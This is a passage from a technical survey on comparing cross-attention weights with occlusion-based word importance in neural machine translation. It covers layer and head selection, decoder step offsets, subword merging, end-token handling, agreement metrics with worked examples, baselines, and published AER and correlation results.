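Li and colleagues measured the AER of cross-attention separately for each layer of two six-layer Transformers. They summed the weights over the heads in each layer, which ranks the source words the same way as averaging. Their baseline used co-occurrence instead of a translation model. It linked each target word to the source word that appeared alongside it in the training data most often relative to chance.

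| Layer | Chinese–English AER (%) | German–English AER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.29 | 88.41 |
| 2 | 52.66 | 72.11 |
| 3 | 45.22 | 56.68 |
| 4 | 51.19 | 53.98 |
| 5 | 86.92 | 82.40 |
| 6 | 92.13 | 93.97 |
| Co-occurrence alone | 65.66 | 52.95 |

Only layers 2 to 4 of the Chinese-English model do better than co-occurrence, and no layer of the German-English model does. The last layer's highest weights are almost all in the wrong place, and averaging the layers mixes the good ones with three or four bad ones. Li and colleagues also trained shallower models, and the last layer was the worst in every model with more than one layer.

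A conclusion about attention in general can depend on which layer's weights the software returns by default. Ding and colleagues used their toolkit's default, which averages the heads of the final layer, and got an AER of 53.4 per cent for German to English. Their own method, which measures how sensitive a target word's probability is to small changes in the source embeddings, scored 36.4. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, used the same model configuration but took the weights from the second-to-last layer. Attention then scored 33.3 for German to English, beating the sensitivity method, although the sensitivity method stayed slightly ahead for French to English, with 25.9 against 27.5.

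Averaging the attention weights of all layers is less harmful than taking the last layer's, but it gives a higher alignment error rate than using the best layer. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) reports error rates of 55.8 per cent for the average and 32.6 for the best layer for German to English, and 23.2 and 17.0 for English to French. In the six translation directions that Chen and colleagues tested, averaging raised the error rate by between 0.4 and 14.3 points. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019) reports error rates well above 50 per cent for the same averaging.

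A published "mean" can be either the average of several error rates or the error rate of the averaged weights, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. The German-English mean of 74.59 that Li and colleagues report is the average of the six error rates in the table. The two measures can differ considerably. The six German-English error rates of Garg and colleagues average 67.6, while the error rate of their averaged weights is 55.8.

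The best layer in one model may be useless in another. Layer 5 was the best in Garg and colleagues' model, with an alignment error rate of 32.6, but in Li and colleagues' model for the same language pair its error rate was 82.40. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, trained one German-English model five times with different random starting values and reported that the best layer was "layer 4 or 5".

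All of these results use AER, which measures plausibility, so the layer that best matches human alignments may not be the one that best matches occlusion. Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention in speech models with the effect of blanking out parts of the recording and found a better match after combining heads and layers, the opposite of the alignment results. One possible reason is that a source word can affect the prediction through every layer, whereas a correct alignment link requires only one layer with a clear peak. A single run of the model yields the weights of all layers, so it is safest to compare each layer with occlusion separately and report them all, along with the average.

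### Heads

The heads within a layer have the same structure and receive the same inputs, so averaging them is a reasonable default. But in an average, a head the model hardly uses counts as much as one it depends on. When Kobayashi and colleagues doubled the number of heads per layer from four to eight, the alignment error rate (AER) of the best layer rose from 47.7 to 49.3. They suspect that the model with eight heads per layer has more heads that do not capture alignment.

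One can instead weight the heads by how much they matter for the prediction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, do this with gradients, which measure how quickly an output changes when one changes an input slightly. For head $h$ with value vectors $v^h_j$, they compute

$$c_h(y_i) = \sum_j \left\lVert \nabla_{v^h_j} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) \right\rVert$$

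and divide by the total over all heads in the layer to get the head's share. The weighted average hardly changed the result for the late layer that best aligns the word being predicted (47.6 instead of 47.7), probably because the heads there behave much alike. It did help in early layers, where the heads are more specialised.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the weights of the different heads as features and learns the combination that best predicts how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. This is a good way to approximate occlusion with less computation, but a poor test of whether attention and occlusion agree, because the training makes them agree as closely as possible. Weighting by gradients raises a milder version of the same problem, since a gradient of the target word's probability already measures the word's sensitivity to the source.

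### Choosing on one set of sentences and testing on another

Choosing the head that best matches occlusion inflates the measured agreement, even when the heads are unrelated to occlusion. Suppose there are 48 such heads, independent of one another, and the source sentence has 20 words. Each head's top word then matches the top word by occlusion for about 5 per cent of target words. In a translation of 20 words, the chance that at least one head matches for four or more words, or 20 per cent, is slightly better than even. Using several hundred sentences reduces the effect of chance, but the chosen head may still suit only that kind of text. The remedy is to choose the layer or head on one set of sentences and measure the agreement on another.

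One can also choose the layer without looking at occlusion. If human alignments are available, the layer with the lowest AER is a defensible choice. Chen and colleagues did without them by training a second model to translate in the opposite direction, extracting alignments from every layer of both models, and choosing the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best on a validation set. For German and English, this was layer 3 in both models, which was also the best layer in both when they later checked against the human alignments of the test set. They point out that Garg and colleagues had picked their best layer on the test set.

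The second model should only help with the choice. Many published alignment results merge the links from both translation directions. This lowers the error rate (in one case from 33.3 to 28.1) but produces a matrix that belongs to neither model. Occlusion measures word importance in one model, so the attention weights should come from that model alone.

### The off-by-one pattern

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention weights of recurrent models with the word links that the statistical tool fast_align found between the source and the models' own translations. In five of six translation directions, the highest attention weight fell on the linked source word for 72.5 to 78.0 per cent of target words. From German to English, the figure was only 14.9 per cent, although the model translated well. In their printed example, all the attention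 weights seemed to be off by one position. They knew of no intuitive explanation and had seen the same thing with other training data.

Such a matrix would show almost no agreement with occlusion, possibly only because of the shift. A simple check is to move the attention matrix by one position in each direction and compare again. If agreement rises sharply, the weights are informative but displaced. The displacement may come from the model or from a labelling mistake in the analysis code. Attention matrices usually have one row per decoding step, and it is easy to label a row with the decoder's input word at that step instead of its output word.

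In Transformers, a similar shift has a clearer cause. At each step the decoder receives the latest target word and predicts the next one. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a German-English model that receives "a" and should produce "student". The early layers put their largest weights on "ein", which corresponds to "a", and the later layers put theirs on "Schüler", which corresponds to "student". The early layers are therefore correctly aligning the input word, and the later layers the output word.

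Chen and colleagues tested this by training small networks to recover words from the decoder's internal vectors. The networks recovered the input word more than 98 per cent of the time in every layer, but the output word at most 83.5 per cent of the time.

### Reading the weights one step later

Chen and colleagues therefore proposed reading the attention for a target word one step later, when the word enters the decoder as input. If $W^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the head-averaged weight on source position $j$ at step $i$ in layer $\ell$, the two possible scores for target word $i$ are

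$$S^{\text{output}}_{ij} = W^{\ell}_{i,j}, \qquad S^{\text{input}}_{ij} = W^{\ell}_{i+1,j}$$

The next table shows the difference this makes in each layer. The output-step figures come from Garg and colleagues' German-English model, and the input-step figures come from Chen and colleagues' model. Both models were tested on the same 508 sentence pairs.

| Layer | AER at the output step (%) | AER at the input step (%) |
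|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 32.6 | 80.5 |
| 6 | 56.3 | 81.5 |

The early layers look useless at the output step but are the best ones at the input step. Garg and colleagues suggested that these layers mainly build up a representation of the translation so far. From the input-step figures, the early layers also seem to track the source of the word just written. This explains some of the damage from averaging layers, since the average mixes weights for two different target words.

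In Chen and colleagues' experiments, moving from the best output-step layer to the best input-step layer lowered AER from 33.3 to 20.9 for German to English and from 36.9 to 28.1 for Chinese to English. The statistical tool GIZA++ scored 18.8 and 19.6 respectively, so only the German to English result came close to it.

Part of the improvement arises because the model has not yet received the next target word at the output step. Forced decoding adds to the advantage. Ferrando and Costa-jussà discuss a German sentence that begins "Herr Kommissar". The human translation starts with "Commissioner", but their model's top prediction for the first word was "Mr". A large output-step weight on "Herr" would make sense for "Mr", but AER would count it as an error. At the input step, the decoder has already received "Commissioner" and does not need to predict it.

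For the same reason, the input step is the wrong one for explaining the prediction. The model computes the weights at that step after the word is in place, to predict the next word. In "die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer", the input step for "Lehrer" is the step at which the model predicts the end of the sentence. Replacing all the attention weights at that step with random numbers would not change the probability of "Lehrer". Ferrando and Costa-jussà also accept that the input step gives lower error rates, but they use the output step because they want to know how the source influences the output.

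Occlusion importance for target word $i$ concerns the prediction at step $i$, so it should be compared with the attention weights from the same step. It can also be compared with the input-step weights, but high agreement there would probably mean only that both measures resemble word alignment. Such agreement could not show that attention to a source word helped produce the target word.

The roles of the layers also change during training. Chen and colleagues found that layer 4 at first aligned the input word and later the output word. Both measures should therefore come from the same saved version of the model.

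### Merging pieces of words

If the model splits words into pieces, the attention matrix has a row for every target piece and a column for every source piece. The usual rule, which Koehn and Knowles state and Li and colleagues also follow, is to add the weights over the pieces of each source word and average them over the pieces of each target word.

Suppose a model translates "the teacher sleeps" as "der Lehrer schläft", splitting "teacher" into "teach" and "er" and "Lehrer" into "Lehr" and "er". These are invented weights for the two pieces of "Lehrer":

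| Target piece | the | teach | er | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| er | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Adding over the source pieces gives "teacher" a weight of 0.50 in the first row and 0.70 in the second. Averaging the two rows gives 0.10 for "the", 0.60 for "teacher" and 0.30 for "sleeps", which again sum to one. Source weights should be added because they are shares of a total. Averaging them would give "teacher" only 0.25 in the first row, less than "sleeps". Target rows should be averaged because adding them would give "Lehrer" a total weight of two, and words with many pieces would count for more in any calculation that pools the values.

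Adding up the weights of a source word's pieces favours long words. If a head spread its weight evenly over all pieces, a word split into three pieces would get three times the weight of a word kept whole. The matching occlusion procedure removes all the pieces of a source word together.

Averaging over the target pieces is more debatable, because the first piece usually depends most on the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that their model predicted the first piece of the name "Burtone" almost entirely from the source, while the later pieces also drew on the pieces before them. They also report that attention often goes to the end of the sentence for the last pieces of split words. The first row alone might therefore be a better match for an occlusion score based on the probability of the whole word, and trying both takes little extra work.

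Garg and colleagues instead choose the source piece with the highest weight for each target piece, then link two words if any of their pieces are linked. In the example, "Lehr" points to "sleeps" and the second piece points to the "er" in "teacher", so "Lehrer" is linked to both "sleeps" and "teacher". This is acceptable for scoring alignments, but it doesn't produce a single top word or a ranking to compare with occlusion.

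### End tokens

Transformers often put large weights on the end-of-sentence symbol and the final punctuation mark, apparently when the prediction depends little on the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) argues that raw attention weights fail to show alignments because of the end-of-sentence symbol. The full stop can have the same effect. In *MASK-ALIGN*, Chen, Sun and Liu (2020) show a sentence in which the highest-weight rule links two occurrences of "in" to the full stop.

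In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's experiments, errors involving end tokens made up 60.6 per cent of all alignment errors at the output step. Setting the weights on these tokens to zero and taking the highest remaining weight lowered AER from 47.7 to 39.3 at the output step and from 29.8 to 23.5 at the input step. The attention was therefore often highest on the right word once the end tokens were excluded. Removing only the end-of-sentence symbol may not be enough, because in one of their five training runs the model used the final punctuation mark instead.

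Researchers also differ in how they count a target word whose highest weight is on the end-of-sentence symbol. Kobayashi and colleagues treat it as having no link, and suspect that earlier studies left the symbol out altogether. This choice can change the AER for the same attention weights. For example, "the man sleeps" and "l' homme dort" have three sure links and no others. If the model gets the first two right but puts its highest weight for "dort" on the end symbol, counting this as a wrong link gives an AER of 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 3), or 0.33. Counting it as no link gives 1 − (2 + 2)/(2 + 3), or 0.20. Removing the symbol gives zero if the next-highest weight is on "sleeps".

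A comparison with occlusion should report results both with and without the end tokens, because the full matrix shows where the weight went, while excluding the end tokens shows how the ordinary words rank by attention weight. The two measures must cover the same source positions in each case, so a researcher who keeps the full stop in the attention matrix also has to occlude it.

After removing the end tokens, one can divide the remaining weights by their sum so that they add up to one again. This keeps the ranking for each target word but can exaggerate small differences. If 95 per cent of the weight was on the end tokens, the other weights become 20 times as large, which hides how little attention the rest of the source received. Reporting the share of attention on the end tokens is therefore useful. Papi and colleagues remove the start and end of the sentence and then standardise the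 weights at each source position, so that a position with a high weight at every step no longer stands out. Unlike dividing by the sum, this can change which source position ranks first.

### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret or repeat a comparison:

- the model, the saved version and the number of training runs with different random starting values
- the layers and heads, how the researcher combined them, and which sentences served to choose them
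- whether the weights come from the output step or the input step
- whether the translation is the model's own
- the rules for merging source pieces and target pieces
- the treatment of the end-of-sentence symbol and final punctuation, with results for both cases and the share of attention they received
- any rescaling of the weights before the comparison

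## How to score the agreement between the two

Once both measures cover the same source positions, each target word has two lists of numbers: its attention weights and its occlusion scores. Suppose a model translates "the man sleeps" as "l' homme dort" and produces these invented values for "homme":

| Source position | Attention weight | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.2 |
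| man | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| sleeps | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| end of sentence | 0.30 | 0.0 |

"Man" ranks first by both attention and occlusion. The end-of-sentence symbol ranks second by attention but last by occlusion, because removing it has no effect. The agreement here looks either perfect or no better than chance, depending on the measure.

### Different scales and signs

The attention weights always sum to one. The drops sum to 2.7 here, and for another target word they might sum to 0.05 or to a negative number, so subtracting one list from the other would be meaningless. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods, and 24 of them considered the importance values from different methods not directly comparable. The interviewees judged agreement mainly by which features ranked highest,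 in what order and with what sign.

Comparing ranks solves the problem of scale but not that of sign. Suppose hiding three source words, one at a time, lowers the target word's log-probability by 0.6, −0.9 and 0.1. If we keep the signs, the second word ranks last, although it has the largest effect. If we take absolute values, it ranks first, but we can no longer tell that it was evidence against the target word. If we clip negative scores to zero, the second word looks the same as a word with no effect.

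Attention weights have no sign, and a model may attend to a word that makes the target word less likely. Absolute occlusion scores are therefore fairer for testing whether attention picks out the words that affect the prediction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also takes absolute values when one of the methods has no sign. For text classifiers and question answering, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible outputs and halve the total. In translation, this sum would cover the whole vocabulary, which suits attention because the weights at a given step are the same whichever target word comes next.

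Some measures need both lists to sum to one. Dividing the drops in the example by their total, 2.7, gives shares of 0.07, 0.78, 0.15 and 0. Drops a hundred times smaller would give the same shares, even though the source would then hardly influence the target word, so the total is worth reporting next to any normalised score. The shares also depend on the scale. If "homme" starts with a probability of 0.90, "man" has 78 per cent of the total drop in log-probability but 63 per cent of the total drop in probability. The division only makes sense without negative scores. For example, 0.6, −0.9 and 0.1 sum to −0.2, so dividing by the sum reverses every sign.

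### The measures, worked through

Top-1 agreement is the share of target words for which both measures rank the same source word first. It ignores everything below first place, and it counts a near tie the same as a clear lead. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used the same kind of score to compare the top features of different classifiers. The classifiers tended to disagree less where one feature had a larger share of the total importance, although the link was negligible on some datasets. A translation study could check for the same pattern by reporting top-1 agreement separately for target words where one source word has a clear lead.

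Top-k overlap compares the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked source positions, $T_k$:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k(\text{attention}) \cap T_k(\text{occlusion})|}{k}$$

In the example, the top two items are "man" and the end symbol by attention, and "man" and "sleeps" by occlusion, so the overlap is one of two. The order within each set does not matter. Some papers, such as *MCIR* (2026), instead divide the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both sets (the Jaccard index), which gives one third here.

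Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau use the complete rankings. With $m$ source positions, no ties, and $d_j$ for the difference between the two ranks of position $j$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of concordant pairs, which both measures put in the same order, and $D$ is the number of discordant pairs. Both coefficients run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Rho squares the rank differences, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones, whereas tau counts every reversed pair equally.

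In the example, "the" and "man" have the same rank in both lists, while the ranks of "sleeps" and the end symbol each differ by two places. Rho is therefore 1 − (6 × 8)/(4 × 15), or 0.2. Of the six pairs, the three that include "man" are concordant and the other three are discordant, so tau is 0.

Clipping can give many source words a score of exactly zero, which creates ties. The usual remedy is tau-b, a variant of Kendall's tau that corrects the denominator for tied pairs.

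The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the sizes of the shares. If $p$ and $q$ are the two lists after normalisation and $r$ is their average,

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{r_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{r_j}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for identical lists and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when no position has weight in both lists. It is low when the two lists divide the total similarly, and positions with tiny shares in both contribute almost nothing to it.

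Removing the end symbol changes some of these scores a great deal:

| Measure | With the end symbol | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same top word | yes | yes |
| Top-2 overlap | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 1/3 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Almost all the divergence came from the end symbol, but tau rises only to one third because the measures still rank "the" and "sleeps" in opposite orders.

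The choice of measure can also decide which of two attention layers looks better. Suppose another layer has weights of 0.15, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.10 for the same target word. Its top word is "sleeps", so it fails on top-1 agreement, while the original layer succeeds. But five of its six pairs are in the same order as by occlusion, so its tau is 0.67, while the original layer's is 0. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three common faithfulness tests can similarly rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of criterion is not neutral and needs to be justified. For someone who wants to know which source word led to a target word, top-1 agreement is the natural first choice.

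The size of $k$ also matters, because two random rankings of $m$ words have an expected top-k overlap of $k/m$. An overlap of one half is therefore what chance would give when $k$ is three and the sentence has six words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) instead lets $k$ vary with the sentence and the method. It counts a word as important if its score is above the sentence average and higher than the scores of both its neighbours. To measure agreement, it takes each word that at least one method selected, calculates the share of methods that selected it, and averages these shares. With two methods, this score is at least one half even if the selections have no words in common, so it is not comparable with ordinary overlap.

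### Why long sentences lower tau

Kendall's tau counts every pair of source words equally, and in a long sentence most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter. Suppose two words of a 25-word sentence determine a target word. Of the 300 pairs, 253 include neither of them. If attention and occlusion agree perfectly on the two important words and order the rest at random, the expected tau is 47/300, or 0.16. In a ten-word sentence, the same agreement would give 17/45, or 0.38. A model's attention could therefore seem less informative just because the test set has longer sentences.

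Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two hypothetical methods both give "great" nearly all the importance. The first gives the remaining six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06, and the second gives them the same scores in reverse order. Tau is −0.43, although the two heat maps would look almost identical to a reader. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) reports a real case from a film-review classifier, where most methods highlighted roughly the same words but the average tau between them was 0.01.

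The same effect may explain a puzzling result for translation. *Attention Calibration for Transformer in Neural Machine Translation* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compared attention in each layer of a Chinese-English Transformer with a gradient-based measure of importance. Tau was between 0.167 and 0.177 in all six layers, even though alignment error rates, which depend only on the top word, differ greatly between the layers of similar models. The layers may really agree equally well with the gradient-based measure, or tau may be too insensitive to the top few words to show any differences between them.

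Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and is 0.99 for their example. For "homme" it is 0.79 with the end symbol and 0.98 without. Pearson's correlation avoids penalising trivial reversals, but a single dominant word can make it high almost by itself. "Great" scores so far above the other six words that any small scores for them would give nearly the same correlation, so Pearson's coefficient adds little to top-1 agreement there. Using Pearson's correlation also does not remove low agreement in general, since Neely and colleagues obtained similar results with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall.

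Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that averages the overlap of the top one, top two, top three and so on, with decreasing weights. The version used in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.86 for "homme". But on four positions, even a completely reversed ranking would score 0.52, so short sentences need their own reference values.

### Content words and function words

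An average over all target words mixes content words with function words. A content word such as "Lehrer" usually depends heavily on the source, while the target prefix may nearly determine an article or preposition. When every occlusion score for a target word is close to zero, the ranking is mostly noise. If top-1 agreement is 80 per cent for content words and 30 per cent for function words, the average for the same model is 55 per cent when half the words are content words and 50 per cent when two fifths are.

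The class of the source words also matters. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compared six methods on a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For three of the gradient-based methods, about 10 per cent of the top four words were punctuation, which was not true of the other methods. These three also had the lowest agreement with other methods, while the remaining three, whose preferences were closer to those of human annotators, agreed more. A low score for attention may therefore reflect a systematic preference, such as one for full stops, which a breakdown by word class would reveal.

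The same study found that methods often choose different words from the same phrase. If attention ranks "great" first and occlusion ranks "teacher" first, scoring by phrase would count this as agreement. That seems reasonable for many purposes, but it also makes chance agreement more likely because there are fewer units to choose from. The study's sentences averaged 24.4 word pieces but only 15.3 phrases.

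### Comparing through human alignments

Many studies score attention and occlusion separately against human word alignments, but similar error rates do not show that the two measures agree. Suppose every target word has exactly one correct link and each measure finds it for 60 per cent of the words. Both measures must then be right on at least 20 per cent of the words. If they are both right on only that 20 per cent, exactly one of them is right on each remaining word, so they agree on 20 per cent of the words. If they are right on the same 60 per cent and choose the same wrong source word for each of the rest, they agree on 100 per cent.

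For accuracies $a$ and $b$, the general limits are

$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \ \le\ \text{top-1 agreement} \ \le\ 1 - |a - b|$$

In the Chinese-English experiments by Li and colleagues, prediction difference had an alignment error rate of 41.77 per cent and the best attention layer had 45.22 per cent. If each word had one correct link, these rates would correspond to accuracies of about 58 and 55 per cent, and the two methods could agree on anywhere from 13 to 97 per cent of the words. Narrowing that range requires comparing their alignments word by word.

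An indirect comparison may also depend on how one converts scores into links. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, compared both attention and human highlights with a simple word-similarity score, which counted a word as important above a chosen threshold. The human highlights matched this reference better than attention did at 85 per cent of the thresholds, but not at the others.

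### What to compare the score with

If both measures ranked $m$ source positions at random, they would choose the same top word with probability $1/m$. Sentences differ in length, so one should average this probability over target words in the same way as the agreement itself. Tau and rho have an expected value of zero under random ranking.

Statistical significance depends heavily on text length, so a significance test against chance is not enough. For news articles averaging 761 words, Jain and Wallace found a mean tau of only 0.16 between attention and the effect of removing words, but the correlation was significant in 95 per cent of cases. For film-review sentences averaging 19 words, tau was about twice as high but significant in only 47 per cent of cases.

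Random choice is also too easy a baseline for translation. Between languages with similar word order, attention and occlusion will both tend to favour source words near the diagonal of the heat map. A diagonal baseline uses only word positions, linking target word $i$ of $n$ to the source position nearest to $i \times m/n$, where $m$ is the number of source words. Its top-1 agreement with occlusion shows how much agreement position alone can produce. For the rank correlations, the baseline can rank source words by their distance from that position.

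Randomly shuffling each target word's attention weights among the source positions gives an estimate of how much agreement to expect by chance. This is most useful for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has no obvious chance level. A stricter baseline gives each target word the attention weights of another target word in the same sentence. This preserves patterns shared across target words, such as a large weight on the end symbol at every step, so any agreement above this baseline must be specific to the target word.

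As a further control, the researcher can train two models that differ only in their random starting values and feed both the same translations by forced decoding. If one model's attention agrees with the other's occlusion scores as closely as with its own, the agreement probably comes from the language pair. For example, both measures may reflect the fact that "man" translates as "homme". Higher agreement within a model than between models is better evidence that a model's attention reflects its own way of translating. The difference could be considerable, because equally good models can rely on different inputs. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compared feature rankings across similarly accurate models for understanding traffic scenes. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement was 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another.

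### A practical ceiling

Attention and occlusion should not be expected to agree perfectly, since even two kinds of occlusion may disagree. If replacing source words with zero embeddings and replacing them with an unknown-word symbol give the same top word for 75 per cent of target words, then 95 per cent is too high a standard for attention. When the replacements are sampled at random, even repeating the same procedure can change the result. Hwang and colleagues found this for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. In one example, two runs on the same loan decision had no feature in common among their top three.

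*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, uses a simple example to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong. A model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference value for a missing input is 0 for both, each input gets half the credit. If it is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit. The survey concludes that a disagreement tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreements to how the methods hide features and how they treat interactions between features.

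It seems that disagreement between attention weights and occlusion can tell us something about the model, even though attention weights have no reference point. If several kinds of occlusion agree closely with each other and attention agrees with none of them, the choice of what replaces the occluded word is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The agreement between two kinds of occlusion is a guide to how high attention can score, but it is not a mathematical upper limit. Suppose both consist of the same true importance plus independent noise of equal size, and their Pearson correlation is 0.5. A noise-free measure of the true importance would then correlate with each of them at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. The agreement can still serve as an approximate ceiling, and attention's score can be reported as a position between the baseline and that ceiling. For example, if the diagonal baseline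 reaches 35 per cent, attention 55 and a second kind of occlusion 75, attention is halfway between the two.

Such a reference level can change how attention's score is interpreted. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five other explanation methods on text classifiers. The average tau between attention and the other methods was 0.18 for a recurrent model and 0.17 for a Transformer, for which they combined the self-attention of all layers. The other methods agreed with each other at 0.43 on the recurrent model but only 0.11 on the Transformer. Attention therefore looks like the outlier only on the recurrent model, even though its average tau is almost the same on both.

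Jain and Wallace had defended their use of tau with a similar comparison. They accepted that unimportant words add noise, but argued that the noise should also lower the agreement between word removal and gradients. Yet that agreement was, on average, more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between word removal and attention. This is a good argument for the recurrent models they tested, but given Neely and colleagues' figures, it may not hold for Transformers.

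In their 2022 paper, Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They cite the low agreement among all methods and doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. For example, nothing in the German "nicht" determines which word of the French negation "ne ... pas" should rank first. They suggest having people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the task, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness. Their objection applies most strongly to treating a low tau as proof that attention is wrong. It applies less to using top-1 agreement on content words, reported with a baseline and a ceiling, to describe how often the two measures pick the same source word.

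## What published comparisons have found

Few researchers have compared occlusion and attention directly in translation. Most have scored each one separately against something else, such as human word alignments, or tried both on a task, such as finding the words a model failed to translate. In the indirect tests that included both, occlusion did better, but how much better depended a good deal on which attention weights the researchers used.

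### Direct comparisons

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared perturbation scores with attention weights by eye. They used 100 altered versions of an English sentence to estimate how strongly each word of a recurrent model's German translation depended on each source word. They then clustered the source and target words in each matrix, because the scores and attention weights are on different scales, and printed the result for one example sentence. The clusters matched overall, although the perturbation scores were more conservative about the function words "to" and "for".

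One sentence is weak evidence, but the same paper also tests both measures on a model trained to have a known bias. The researchers collected about 6,000 English-French sentence pairs in which the French used the informal "tu", and put the word "However" in front of each English sentence. They added a million pairs without "however" and trained a translation model on the mixture. The model translated "However, you might think this is good" into informal French, and used formal French when "However" was removed. The perturbation scores and the attention weights both connected "However" with the informal French words. In this case both measures identified the true cause, even though a bilingual person would not have linked those words.

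The paper's remark that its explanations closely resemble attention scores influenced a later comparison of several importance measures. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) judged the perturbation method complicated to implement and used attention weights instead. Their results for this "causal model" are therefore results for attention and are not evidence about perturbation.

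Jain and Wallace made a more systematic comparison for text classification. They removed each word of a text in turn, recorded how much the output of a recurrent classifier changed, and correlated these changes with the attention weights. The table gives the mean Kendall's tau for each task, or a range of means where they reported several classes or versions of the task.

| Task | Average length in words | Kendall's tau |
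|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 19 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 179 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 20 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 115 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 36 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 1,858 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 2,188 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 761 | 0.16 |
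| Questions about artificial stories | 8–421 | 0.11–0.31 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 14 | 0.43–0.44 |

All the correlations are positive, but none are strong. The hospital records are by far the longest texts and have some of the highest correlations, so length alone does not explain the differences.

Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so each vector contains information about only one word. With this encoder, tau between attention and word removal was about 0.375 higher on average. This is probably their most useful result for translation, because it suggests that much of the disagreement arises when the encoder mixes information between words, and translation encoders do a lot of this mixing. The tau values themselves are harder to apply to translation, because a classifier computes one set of attention weights per text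 and has a few possible outputs, whereas a translation model computes new weights for every target word and chooses from a vocabulary of thousands.

For translation, the closest result to these figures is from Lu and colleagues, who found a tau of 0.167 to 0.177 between a Transformer's attention weights and gradients. Their method differs from occlusion in two ways. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change instead of a removal, and they calculated the gradients for encoder vectors, each of which contains information about several words. The second difference should, if anything, have raised the correlation, because attention weights also apply to encoder vectors rather than words.

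The low values may be due to the gradients as much as to attention. To improve the model's attention, Lu and colleagues also trained a mask to find the positions where disturbing the weights most damaged the translation. Tau between this mask and the gradients was only 0.219 to 0.226, so 0.17 is not such a bad result for attention.

None of these translation studies reports a rank correlation between attention weights and the effect of occluding source words. The comparison by Papi and colleagues comes close, but it concerns speech. For written text, most of the evidence comes from tests that score the two measures separately.

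### Comparisons through word alignments

Two studies measured the alignment error rate (AER) of both cross-attention and prediction difference, the occlusion measure that replaces a source word's embedding with zeros. Li and colleagues introduced prediction difference in the first study, in 2019. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is the second, and its first author is a different Li. All the models are Transformers, and the 2019 attention figures are for the best layer.

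| Study | Direction | Attention AER (%) | Prediction difference AER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chinese–English | 45.22 | 41.77 |
| 2019 | German–English | 53.98 | 42.81 |
| 2020 | Chinese–English, 237,000 training pairs | 55.0 | 50.6 |
| 2020 | Chinese–English, 22 million training pairs | 42.1 | 32.7 |
| 2020 | German–English, 4.5 million training pairs | 48.7 | 34.1 |

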